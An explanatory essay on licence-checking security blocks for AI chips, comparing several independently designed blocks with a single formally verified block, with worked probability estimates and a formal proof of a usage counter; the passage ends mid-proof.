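# Independently designed and formally verified security blocks for AI chips

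## What a licence-checking block on an AI chip is, and what a logic bug in it would do

A security block is a small circuit on an AI chip that checks for a valid licence and stops an essential operation without one. The licence is a message from an authorizer, the party that holds the cryptographic keys, and it allows a set amount of further work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of these blocks throughout every AI accelerator, so that a chip soon stops computing if it no longer receives licences. If the block's design contains an error, someone may be able to use the chip without a licence (a bypass) and without tampering with the hardware. Every copy of the block will contain the same error.

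O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make. Export controls use this to restrict sales, but the seller and the government mostly lose sight of a chip once it has left the country. *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page in favour of tracking chips, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. A chip that needs fresh licences would be of little use to a smuggler. Authorities could also withhold licences more widely if a new AI system turned out to be dangerous.

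Petrie's block is a dead man's switch that stops the chip if no new licence arrives. A remote "off" command seems simpler, but a thief can block it by disconnecting the chip from the internet or putting it in a shielded room.

### One block, from power-on to stop

At power-on, the block's usage allowance, a counter inside it, is zero, and the block prevents the operation it controls from running. It then generates a nonce, a number used once, which will tie the licence to this request. In Petrie's main design, the 128-bit nonce comes from a true random number generator, a circuit that turns physical noise into random bits. He uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that never settles, and takes the randomness from tiny irregularities in its timing. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any already licensed at about 10⁻²⁵ (the inputs he lists give a figure closer to 10⁻²⁶,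 but either is negligible).

The chip sends the nonce to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer approves the nonce by adding a digital signature, made with a private key that only the authorizer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer wires this public key into the block, so the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

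When the licence comes back, the block checks the signature against its public key and the nonce it sent. If the licence is valid, the block raises the usage allowance by a set amount; otherwise, nothing changes. The block then permits the operation it controls, lowering the allowance by one each time, until the allowance reaches zero. After that, it needs another valid licence to start again. Switching the chip off erases any remaining allowance.

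The operation that the block controls can be very simple. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a packet of data left or right according to the first bit of its address. A chip produces wrong results if its packets go to the wrong places, so controlling many such switches amounts to controlling the chip. The design treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the on-chip processor that might carry nonces and licences back and forth. If that processor were compromised, it could hold up a licence but could not forge one.

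### Where the idea stands in December 2026

Before designing these blocks, Petrie designed a licence check in firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) works out a minimal version of "offline licensing", which Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their respective colleagues had proposed in outline. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. The sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, or about twelve days at one gigahertz. The chip records the serial number and afterwards accepts only higher ones. The scheme needs firmware that the chip verifies at start-up, protection against a return to older versions, and memory that an outsider cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggested that its H100 chip already had all of these, and Petrie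 guessed that a robust version would take about six months to develop. This quicker approach leaves the chip exposed to physical attack, because a skilled attacker with the chip on a bench has only a few points to defeat. Petrie's 2025 design uses thousands of blocks to address this weakness.

Nobody has publicly shown a working licence-checking block. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded twenty mechanisms by readiness and put Petrie's off-switch under "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough of the world's chips.

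American law is moving faster, though on a different matter. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track or inventory advanced AI chips sent abroad. It is one of three bills that Congress is attaching to the annual defence bill. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, had agreed to include them. The final votes and text were still to come, but people familiar with the talks told her the bills had changed little.

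The version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require exported chips to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, but would not make them stop working. Periodic inspections can satisfy the requirement, as can timing how long a chip's reply takes to reach a trusted server. Under one clause, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund calls this a prohibition, which seems to overstate it, because on its face the clause means only that the Act does not order a kill switch, and a later item leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers alone. The amendment also calls for repeated studies of stronger mechanisms, which may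 cover ways of preventing unauthorized use. An earlier version asked more directly for an assessment of mechanisms that would slow a chip down or disable it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*.

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, was preparing a bill to track chips and keep them from booting without a proper licence. He conceded that the licence requirement was technically harder, and the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only tracking. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year. According to an account of the interview by Infobae, an Argentine news site, advanced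 processors would need a licence to operate and each would have to verify it before connecting. Until he publishes the text, nobody can tell whether the bill would allow the check to run in firmware or require dedicated circuits like Petrie's. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches of any kind.

### What counts as a logic bug

Engineers write a circuit like the security block as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the values that the circuit stores and how they change at each tick of the clock. Software tools then turn the code into gates and the gates into a physical layout. A logic bug is an error in the circuit's design that is present in every copy and that someone can exploit without altering the chip. Petrie calls it a logical flaw and gives the example of a timing glitch that wrongly changes the usage allowance.

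He does not explain the glitch, but in his flow chart the block checks the allowance before subtracting from it, which could allow one. Suppose the allowance is one and two operations reach the block a clock tick apart. The block checks the counter for the first operation, finds one unit and lets it through. If it checks for the second before subtracting for the first, it finds the same unit and lets that operation through too. It then subtracts twice. The first subtraction takes the counter to zero, and the second makes it roll over to its highest value, because a plain binary counter has no negative numbers. With a 64-bit counter and a billion operations a second, the chip would then run for more than 500 years before the allowance ran out.

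This bug is invented, and an attacker would need one genuine licence to get started and would have to keep the power on. Still, it has the features that matter: the circuit does exactly what its RTL prescribes, the attacker needs only a program that sends two operations at the right moment, and a test that never hits that moment will pass. It is also harder to correct than a bug in the firmware scheme, because nobody can rewrite a block's logic after it is manufactured. In the firmware scheme the manufacturer can issue an update, although Petrie warned in 2024 that owners who stay on a flawed release could go on exploiting the flaw indefinitely.

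Petrie lists several other ways to defeat the system, which differ in what the attacker has to do and in whether extra copies of the block hinder the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Effect of more copies of one design |
|---|---|---|
| Logic bug | Sends inputs that the designers failed to foresee | None: the same inputs work on every copy |
| Physical tampering | Edits the circuit, for example with a focused ion beam | Each copy needs its own delicate edit |
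| Induced fault | Disturbs a correct circuit with a laser or a voltage change so that it skips a check | Many copies must fail, ideally at separate moments |
| Stolen key | Signs licences with the authorizer's private key | None |
| Broken cryptography | Forges signatures, perhaps with a quantum computer | None, if all copies use one algorithm |

Two of these rows in Petrie's paper use the word "glitch" in different senses. Voltage glitching forces an error in a soundly designed circuit, while the timing glitch in his example of a logical flaw is part of the design and needs no outside interference. If a key is stolen or the algorithm is broken, the block may accept an illegitimate licence while following its own rules correctly. The authorizer can guard against key theft with measures outside the chip, such as requiring several parties to sign. A logic bug lets an attacker bypass the check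 even when the keys and the algorithm are secure.

In a borderline case, an attacker might write a workload that uses only paths on the chip that no block controls. This also requires no tampering, but the mistake is in where the designers put the blocks, and Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to address it.

### Ten thousand copies, one flaw

How much the copies help depends on who is attacking and what they want. Petrie's main security goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary he considers is a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret billion-dollar project with hardware expertise. A more ambitious version of the goal covers a state that has the chips and works openly. Such a state may have had people inside the chip's design or manufacture, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

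If the billion-dollar project tried physical tampering, it would have to bypass many blocks on each chip. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must bypass every block, and in another that a majority would be enough. If a majority is enough, a chip with 10,000 blocks needs more than 5,000 edits and 10,000 chips need more than 50 million, which leaves the project less than $20 per edit. The edits must also leave the working logic next to them unharmed. If each had a 99.9% chance of doing so, independently of the rest, a chip would survive 5,000 edits less than 1% of the time. These success rates are made up, but they show that redundancy is so strong here because each block an attacker must bypass takes separate work and adds another chance of failure.

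A logic bug removes both of those obstacles. The probability that the block's design contains an exploitable error is the same whether a chip has one copy of the block or 10,000. The project can spend its whole billion on studying a single design, and any exploit it finds will work on every block of every chip that uses that design, for the cost of running a program. A state that took part in the design may already have the RTL to study. Making several physical layouts from the same RTL, which Petrie also suggests, would not remove the error, because the tools would reproduce it in each layout.

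Petrie's second goal is to prevent anyone from using the blocks to harm legitimate users, whether by stopping their chips, leaking their data or tampering with their computations. An error that makes a block reject valid licences would cause a false lock, which means that a properly licensed chip stops working. If the blocks are identical, the same error could stop all of an owner's chips under the same conditions. Petrie acknowledges that risk and expects engineers to contain it with the methods they ordinarily use to check other parts of a chip.

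Petrie's table of attacks lists two countermeasures to bugs that permit a bypass. The first is to "use multiple, independently designed security blocks on each chip", so that an attacker has to find a separate exploit for each type. The second is to "prioritize minimal, auditable designs and use formal verification to eliminate logical bugs." Formal verification is mathematical proof that a design meets a stated specification for every possible input, within a stated model. Petrie does not rank the two or say how much of a budget each should get. The first allows for a bug in any one design but relies on separate teams not all making the same mistake. It also adds work to the second, because each additional design has to be audited and verified.

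## The case for several independently designed blocks on each chip

The defender of a computer system usually has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that locking a chip can reverse this. The attacker wants a working chip at the end, so they have to get past many blocks without damaging the logic next to each one, and a few failures may spoil the computation. The defense can work even if the attacker defeats many of the blocks, and the defender does not need to know in advance which ones are weak.

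Adding identical blocks makes physical tampering harder, but only adding different designs helps against a logic bug, because identical blocks share the same bugs. If a chip has 2,000 blocks of each of five designs, an attacker must find five bugs instead of one, as long as an exploit for one design fails on the others and the chip stays unusable until the attacker has defeated all five. Whether a real chip would meet these conditions depends on how much the designs differ and where the engineers place the blocks.

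### Four ways to check a licence

Petrie's main design relies on the assumptions that its random numbers are unpredictable and that nobody can forge a public-key signature. If an attacker could bias the random number generator, nonces would repeat and old licences would work again. Petrie concedes that the integrity of such generators is hard to verify. He suggests mixing several sources of randomness and sketches three other blocks that each drop an assumption.

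One block avoids random numbers by making its nonce from its own identity number and a stored count of the licences it has used. The count has to survive a loss of power, so the block keeps it in antifuses, which are links that a high voltage turns permanently into conductors. Each licence uses up one antifuse, and about 2,000 would cover daily licences for five years. The block depends on an outside source for the high voltage, probably a single circuit shared with other blocks, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable it. The count would then stop increasing, and the most recent licence would work a second time unless the block refuses to continue when a write fails.

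Another block replaces the public-key signature with a symmetric key, a 256-bit secret shared by the block and the authorizer. The block still generates a random nonce, and it checks the reply with AES, a standard cipher. Petrie proposes this because quantum computers may one day break the common public-key algorithms, and experts are still reviewing the replacements. However, the chip then contains a secret, which an attacker can try to extract by probing the circuit or measuring its power consumption. Petrie would give every block its own key, so that extracting one key unlocks only one block.

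The last block uses no cryptography. A trusted factory writes 10,000 secret bits into it and gives the authorizer a copy. The nonce selects 50 positions, and a licence is valid if it contains the right bits for those positions. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits of the secret, so Petrie makes the licences monthly and allows for roughly 100 over five years. By then an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. A typical nonce would select 25 bits that the eavesdropper knows and 25 that they have to guess, which takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each attempt and estimates that the guessing would take about a year.

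That estimate could be too high or too low. An attacker who restarts the block to get a new nonce before each guess will sometimes draw an easy one. An attacker who knows half the secret and guesses the rest has a 3/4 chance of getting any one bit right, so the average chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. With a one-second delay for the nonce and another for the check, the attack would take about six weeks. However, positions drawn at random overlap, so the eavesdropper would probably know about 3,900 bits rather than 5,000, and the same calculation then gives more than four years. In either case, a correct guess gives the attacker one month of use from one block.

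### How different the designs have to be

Petrie's suggestions for varying the blocks differ greatly in how much of the design they change. The smallest change is to make several physical layouts from the same RTL. An attacker with a focused ion beam would then have to work out where to cut in each layout, but a logic bug in the RTL would appear in all of them.

Petrie suggests a deeper change, which is to keep the overall architecture but replace its signature scheme, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), with various other public-key algorithms. This helps if someone breaks one of the algorithms. It also helps against some logic bugs, because a new algorithm needs a new circuit to check the signature, and a mistake in the old circuit will probably not recur there. But everything outside that circuit stays the same. The hypothetical bug that makes the usage allowance roll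 over to its highest value is in the counter, so an attacker could exploit it on every block with that counter, whichever algorithm checks the licence. The stored-counter, symmetric-key and no-cryptography blocks would also share the bug if a single team built them and reused its allowance logic, as a team short of time would be tempted to do.

Wholly separate designs avoid this, because each team writes its own RTL, including the allowance counter, from the specification without seeing the others' work. Petrie seems to call for this when he advises using "independently designed" blocks to guard against logic bugs. His reasons for the variants mostly concern attackers with unexpected abilities, such as a secret method of breaking a cipher. A chipmaker could pursue both aims by having each team build a different variant. If one team implemented all five algorithms, the blocks would be protected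 against broken cryptography but could still share a bug in the counter, whereas five teams all using ECDSA would avoid the shared counter but remain vulnerable to a break of ECDSA.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an arrangement that falls between these cases. It uses guarantee processors, which are larger security processors that accompany an AI chip and check that the chip's owner follows agreed rules. The builder would buy guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and have the device check that their outputs agree. Engineers use a similar technique, lock-step, to tolerate faults in safety equipment. If one manufacturer's circuit contained an error or a backdoor, the outputs would differ. If the error were in the instructions, the check would miss it because all the processors would carry out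 the same wrong step.

### Room on the chip

Most of the main block's gates check the signature. Petrie cites a circuit of about 9,000 gates for this, multiplies by four transistors per gate and rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Their share of the chip's area would differ somewhat because some circuits pack more tightly than others.

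The cited circuit does only part of what the block must do. *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes a small 16-bit processor of 8,958 gates that runs a program for point multiplication, the main calculation in elliptic-curve cryptography. Checking an ECDSA signature takes two point multiplications, a hash (a short digest of the message) and some further arithmetic.

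*Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011), by the same researchers, breaks down the gate counts of closely related processors. The smallest version that does only point multiplication has 9,301 gates: about 3,650 for the processor itself, 2,700 for its program and 2,950 for working memory. Petrie's 9,000 gates therefore probably include a program and memory, but only enough for point multiplication. Including everything needed to check a signature raised the total to 15,747 gates for one type of curve and 16,618 for the other.

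At 16,000 gates, a block has 64,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks take up 0.8% of the H100's total. Petrie's claim that they would need less than 1% holds for blocks of fewer than 20,000 gates. A modern block might come close to that size, because Wenger and Hutter used 191- and 192-bit curves and the SHA-1 hash function. Engineers today normally use 256-bit curves, and experts no longer consider SHA-1 secure. The block is fast enough, since Petrie's licences last for days and the signature check took between 0.9 and 1.4 million clock cycles, or about a millisecond at one gigahertz. Auditors would have to check both the block's processor and its stored program of more than 1,500 entries, since a bug could be in either.

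The figure for the symmetric-key block is much further off. Petrie gives 20 square micrometres for an AES circuit, made in a 40-nanometre process, that resists attempts to read its secrets from its power consumption. The abstract of the paper he cites, *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), claims an area saving of at least 55% over the best earlier scheme but gives no absolute size. One simple gate in that process takes up roughly a square micrometre, so 20 square micrometres would hold a couple of dozen gates. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues needed 2,400 gates for an unprotected AES circuit, the smallest reported at the time, so the true area must be in the thousands of square micrometres.

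Petrie's conclusion still holds after the correction, because his estimate left a wide margin. At four transistors per gate, 10,000 AES circuits of 2,400 gates would need 0.12% of the H100's transistors. A longer key and protection against power measurements might triple the size of each circuit, but the total would still be under 0.4%.

### What independence would be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a 0.2 chance of containing an exploitable logic bug. With one design, the risk is 0.2 however many copies of it the chip has. If an attacker must defeat two independent designs, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If the attacker must defeat five, it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Probably no amount of extra testing on a single design would reduce the risk that much.

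Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the designs fail independently, meaning that a bug in one makes a bug in the next no more likely. Experiments with separately written programs cast doubt on this assumption. Anything the designs share can also greatly increase the risk. Suppose that five blocks share their allowance counter, that the counter has a 0.1 chance of an exploitable bug, and that the other parts bring each block's risk up to the same 0.2 as before. Five blocks in a row then leave a risk of just over 0.1, because a bug in the counter defeats them all. That is about 300 times the risk with fully independent designs, so most of the benefit depends on separating the designs completely.

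Engineers used different designs for protection long before anyone proposed locking AI chips. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when Algirdas Avizienis proposed running several different programs that do the same job, so that a fault in one would not necessarily bring down the system. In the 1990s, researchers began to apply the idea to deliberate attacks, aiming to make attackers start again on each new target instead of repeating an attack that had already worked.

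The survey also warns that diversity helps only if each component is reasonably secure. If each of five independent designs had a 0.9 chance of containing an exploitable bug, an attacker would have a 0.59 chance of being able to defeat all five. At 0.05 each, that chance would be about three in ten million. A chipmaker that spread a fixed budget over five hurried designs could easily lose more security by weakening each design than it gained from having five. Adding designs also raises the cost, which is the main drawback the survey lists.

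### In series or in separate regions

This assumes that an attacker has to defeat every design, but Petrie sometimes says that disabling "the majority" of the blocks is enough. For physical tampering, that halves the number of edits needed. For logic bugs, the difference can be far larger, depending on how the engineers arrange the blocks.

Chip designers could put the blocks in series, with at least one block of each design on every path that a useful computation has to take. An attacker with exploits for four of the five designs would still be unable to run a useful computation. Alternatively, they could give each design its own region of the chip. This is simpler, because each team's block has to fit into only one part of the layout, but a single exploit would free a whole region.

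| Arrangement | What the attacker gets | Chance that the necessary bugs exist |
|---|---|---|
| One design throughout | The whole chip | 0.2 |
| Five designs in series on every path | The whole chip | 0.00032 |
| Five designs, one region each | At least one region | 0.67 |
| Five designs, one region each | At least three regions | 0.058 |
| Five designs, one region each | The whole chip | 0.00032 |

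These figures again assume five regions of equal size and independent designs with a 0.2 risk each. On average, an attacker could free 20% of the chip, whether the regions use separate designs or the same one. Using separate designs replaces a one-in-five chance of losing the whole chip with a two-in-three chance of losing at least part of it. If defeating a majority of the blocks is enough to make the chip useful to an attacker, and there are equal numbers of each type, the risk is 0.058, about 180 times as high as when all five types must be defeated.

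Whether locking part of a chip matters depends on how useful the rest is. Petrie thinks a fault anywhere on the chip would make the overall computation wrong. But manufacturers often sell large chips with some faulty units switched off, and the remaining units give correct results, which weakens this claim. An attacker might similarly write programs that avoid locked regions.

That would give them less than a full chip, but Petrie's main concern is with attackers who use 10,000 chips or more, and they can compensate by using more chips. If one exploit frees a fifth of each chip, then 50,000 chips do roughly the work of 10,000. The estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 would be equivalent to 28,000 fully working ones. The real figure could be higher if the working fifth has the whole chip's memory to itself, or lower if it is cut off from that memory.

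The effect of a locked block also depends on what it controls. If each block controls an arithmetic unit, the attacker loses only one unit for each block that stays locked. If the blocks control something that every region needs, such as the route to memory, a few locked blocks can stop the entire chip. Petrie leaves this choice open. He favours placing blocks wherever they interfere least with the chip's timing, which makes them easier to add but may not put them at the operations the chip needs most.

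Series placement avoids this uncertainty but takes some care to build. It is safer for each block to do part of the work than to collect a yes or no from each of the five types and run the operation only if all five answers are yes. The circuit that combined the answers would be a single design that every path relies on, and a bug there would defeat all five types at once. Petrie's packet switch, which reads one bit of the address, is well suited to dividing the work. A packet bound for one of 32 destinations can pass through five such switches, one for each bit of the address, and each switch can belong to a different type of block. The packet arrives only if all five are working, so no separate circuit is needed to combine their answers.

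Petrie recommends a layout audit to confirm that "several security blocks" control every path. Blocks of the same type would pass that audit and still share any logic bug, so the audit should count the types on each path. With five types on every path, 10,000 blocks would protect 2,000 places rather than 10,000. Placing blocks in series also increases the risk of a false lock, because a path would stop if any one of its blocks wrongly rejected a licence.

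### Blocks from rival blocs

Separate designs can also protect against deliberate flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask how countries that distrust each other could rely on the same device for controlling AI chips. A country might fear that the device's designer had hidden a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they think such a subtle weakness would be hard to find in a finished design.

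The countries could review an existing design in detail or develop a new one together. If they cannot cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each design and manufacture a security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

This is series placement with two designs. A bloc that hid a backdoor in its own processor would gain nothing, because the other bloc's processor would still give the correct answer. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed that the two were not colluding. The designs should be more independent than those of two contractors hired by one chipmaker, because engineers in hostile blocs are unlikely to share code or staff. But both designs would follow the same specification, and a mistake in it could appear in both processors.

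Aarne and Petrie expect the extra cost to be bearable, giving the example of security measures rising from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. Comparing the two outputs is a harder problem, because anyone who can tamper with the part that compares them can defeat both processors. Both blocs therefore have to trust the enclosure around that part. One solution they suggest is to nest several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Requiring the outputs to match also means that either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in another scheme, where each bloc would build the controls for the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but probably not for the processor, because a bloc could plant flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict its rival's chips.

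The idea could carry over to Petrie's small blocks. Each bloc would contribute its own types of block, and every path would run through at least one block from each side. If each block did part of the work, as in the example of the five switches, nobody would need to trust a separate circuit for comparing outputs. But one factory would make the whole chip, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's scheme each bloc manufactures its own processor. A bloc that distrusted the factory would have to rely on the checks Petrie proposes against supply-chain tampering, which are auditing the final design and taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips.

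## The case for one small block, proved correct

A chipmaker with a fixed budget might reasonably refuse to build five designs. Five teams sharing the money would probably check each block only partly, and a partial check can miss the bug an attacker needs. The chipmaker could instead spend the whole budget on one block that does a single job and stores very little, and check it completely. Every copy of the block would share any bug in its design, but a proof that a bug is absent would also cover every copy.

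Suppose, for illustration, that every new design starts with an exploitable bug, and that each month of checking halves the chance that one remains. Ten months on one design reduce that chance to 1 in 1,024. Two months on each of five independent designs leave each with a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed, so the chance that all five are flawed is (1/4)⁵, which is also 1 in 1,024. Five designs are safer if later months of checking find less than early ones. One design is safer if each team spends its first month getting started, or if the work ends in a proof that rules out a whole class of bugs at once, which is what supporters of the single block are counting on.

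### A mechanism small enough to inspect

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017), a university course on computer security, was still teaching from them four decades later. The first principle is to "keep the design as simple and small as possible." Saltzer and Schroeder argue that normal use does not reveal unwanted ways in, because ordinary users do not look for them, so someone has to read the software line by line and examine the hardware. That is practical only if the design is small.

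This applies closely to a licence check. If the block wrongly stopped a licensed chip, the customer would complain within days. If it let chips run without a licence, customers who always had a licence would never notice, and anyone who did notice might prefer to keep quiet.

A system's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. On Petrie's chip, this is little more than the blocks and their placement, because the design treats everything outside a block as untrusted. His block also follows the second principle, which is to refuse access unless there is a positive reason to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder expected a mistake in such a mechanism to show up as a wrongful refusal, which people notice quickly. A counter that rolls over from zero to its highest value is an exception, because it allows access that should be refused.

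Another of the principles is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because no single accident or breach of trust can open it. This is mainly an argument for dividing the authorizer's key between several parties rather than for using several block designs, since a single design can require two signatures.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no complete method for keeping flaws out of a large general-purpose system. They attributed the difficulty to the requirement being negative, since the system must prevent every unauthorized action. Formal verification can prove that a system meets such a requirement, within the proof's stated model, if the system is small enough.

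### What HACMS tested

David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), who came up with the original idea of the flexible guarantee processor, says in the talk *flexHEG* that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs." He cites as evidence HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His claim excludes supply-chain and physical attacks. A logic bug in a chip resembles the software bugs he has in mind, because an attacker exploits it by sending inputs. He also expects AI to make proofs much cheaper.

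*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that, at the start, a red team of professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it discards any message that is malformed or not authenticated, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every genuine message that arrives. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and failed to break in. A licence-checking block needs close equivalents of both proofs, the first to prevent a bypass and the second to prevent a false lock.

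In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified camera program and used seL4, a small verified operating-system core, to isolate it from the flight software. They gave the red team full administrator access to the camera's side. The attackers destroyed the camera program but could not get out or disturb the flight. DARPA's *HACMS* case study says that the team repeated the attack on a Boeing helicopter with two test pilots on board, and that the system has "yet to be successfully hacked."

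In *The Fracture Project* (2017), Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, credits the researchers with unprecedented security against many important classes of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The testers found that one aircraft could violate its geofence, the software that keeps it inside a set area, because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. Other weaknesses were in communications, which the programme had largely left out of scope, and in tools that non-experts trusted for guarantees the tools did not give.

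The claim "completely free of exploitable bugs" is too strong. In HACMS, attackers with the source code and six weeks could not break in by the routes the proofs were meant to close, but a billion-dollar project could spend years attacking a licence-checking block. The HACMS proofs also relied on the hardware being correct, whereas the hardware of a security block must itself be proved correct.

A test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, gives more direct evidence of what a proof can do. Fisher and colleagues report that John Regehr fed randomly generated programs to many C compilers and found 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness. Its bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. After the CompCert team fixed them, testing that used about six years of processor time found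 no case where CompCert produced wrong code.

### From a specification to a proof

Verifying a block starts with a specification, a plain statement of what the block must and must not do. The engineers also have to state what they assume about the block's surroundings. For each HACMS program it checked, Draper Laboratory modelled surroundings such as the program's memory, and it often had to revise these models after a proof failed. A licence-checking block needs hardly any such model because everything outside it is untrusted. The engineers can let every input take any value at every clock tick, and assume only that the power, clock and reset work normally.

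They then turn each sentence of the specification into a property, a formula that a tool can test against the RTL. This can be the hardest step. *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) describes properties as scarce and hard to write, although open designs and tools are plentiful. This step is easier when the job is narrow. *VeriCHERI* (2024) uses only four properties to check the security of a processor with built-in memory protection. It tests them on the RTL itself because a proof about a more abstract description can miss timing leaks.

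A model checker treats the RTL as a set of states and transitions. A state is the value of every stored bit at one clock tick, and a transition is a possible step to the next state. The checker covers every sequence of inputs. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) explains that the checker either proves the property for runs of any length or returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. Bounded model checking is weaker because it covers only a chosen number of ticks after the start.

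Engineers often use induction to prove that a property holds however long the chip runs. They show that it holds just after a reset, and that if it holds at one tick, it also holds at the next.

The arithmetic that checks the signature needs a separate proof. A specialist builds this proof in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. It shows that the circuit accepts a licence exactly when the signature equation holds. The proof about the rest of the block can then treat the signature checker as a single yes-or-no signal. Neither proof shows that signatures cannot be forged; that remains an assumption about the cryptography.

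Finally, the engineers have to show that the gates match the RTL. An equivalence checker pairs each stored bit in the RTL with one in the gate-level circuit and proves that both always take the same next value. The seL4 team similarly proved that its software's machine code kept the meaning of the source code, so nobody had to trust the compiler.

### A counter that wraps, and one that cannot

The usage allowance is a good example because its specification is short. The counter is zero after a reset, rises only after a valid licence for the current nonce, and never wraps below zero. Let a(t) be the allowance at tick t, and let v(t) be 1 if the block accepts a licence at that tick and 0 otherwise. The block accepts a licence only if the signature on the current nonce is valid and the counter has room for the new allowance.

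| Property in words | Property as a formula |
|---|---|
| A reset sets the allowance to zero | reset(t) = 1 ⇒ a(t+1) = 0 |
| The allowance rises only when the block accepts a licence | a(t+1) > a(t) ⇒ v(t) = 1 |
| Without a licence, an allowance of zero stays at zero | a(t) = 0 and v(t) = 0 ⇒ a(t+1) = 0 |

The arrow means "implies". The third property follows from the second, because a counter that wraps below zero jumps to its highest value, which is a rise. Checking the third property separately is still useful, because a failure would identify the cause.

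The invented timing bug described earlier arises if the block subtracts from the allowance one tick after it permits an operation. Let g(t) be 1 if the block permits an operation at tick t, which it does if there is a request and a(t) > 0. If each licence is worth L operations, the faulty counter follows the rule

a(t+1) = a(t) + L·v(t) − g(t−1).

With a three-bit counter, which holds values from 0 to 7, and licences worth one operation each, a model checker would return a counterexample like this:

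| Tick | Allowance | Licence accepted | Operation permitted | Subtraction due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | No | No | No |

The block permits the second operation at tick 2, before it has subtracted the first, and the counter wraps at tick 4 without a new licence.

A bounded check can reach this bug because the example uses small numbers. If a licence covered a day's work at a billion operations a second, L would be 86.4 trillion, and the counter could not wrap until L + 3 ticks after the first licence. A bounded check of the first million ticks would find nothing wrong. Engineers can shrink the counter and the licence, as in this example, or use induction. Induction does not have to start from a reset, so it immediately finds the bad step, where the allowance is zero and a subtraction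 is still due.

To fix the counter, the block can subtract in the same tick as it permits the operation:

a(t+1) = a(t) + L·v(t) − g(t).

The proof uses two extra counts that exist only on paper. Let u(t) be the number of operations permitted since the last reset and n(t) the number of licences accepted since then. The claim is that

a(t) + u(t) = L·n(t)

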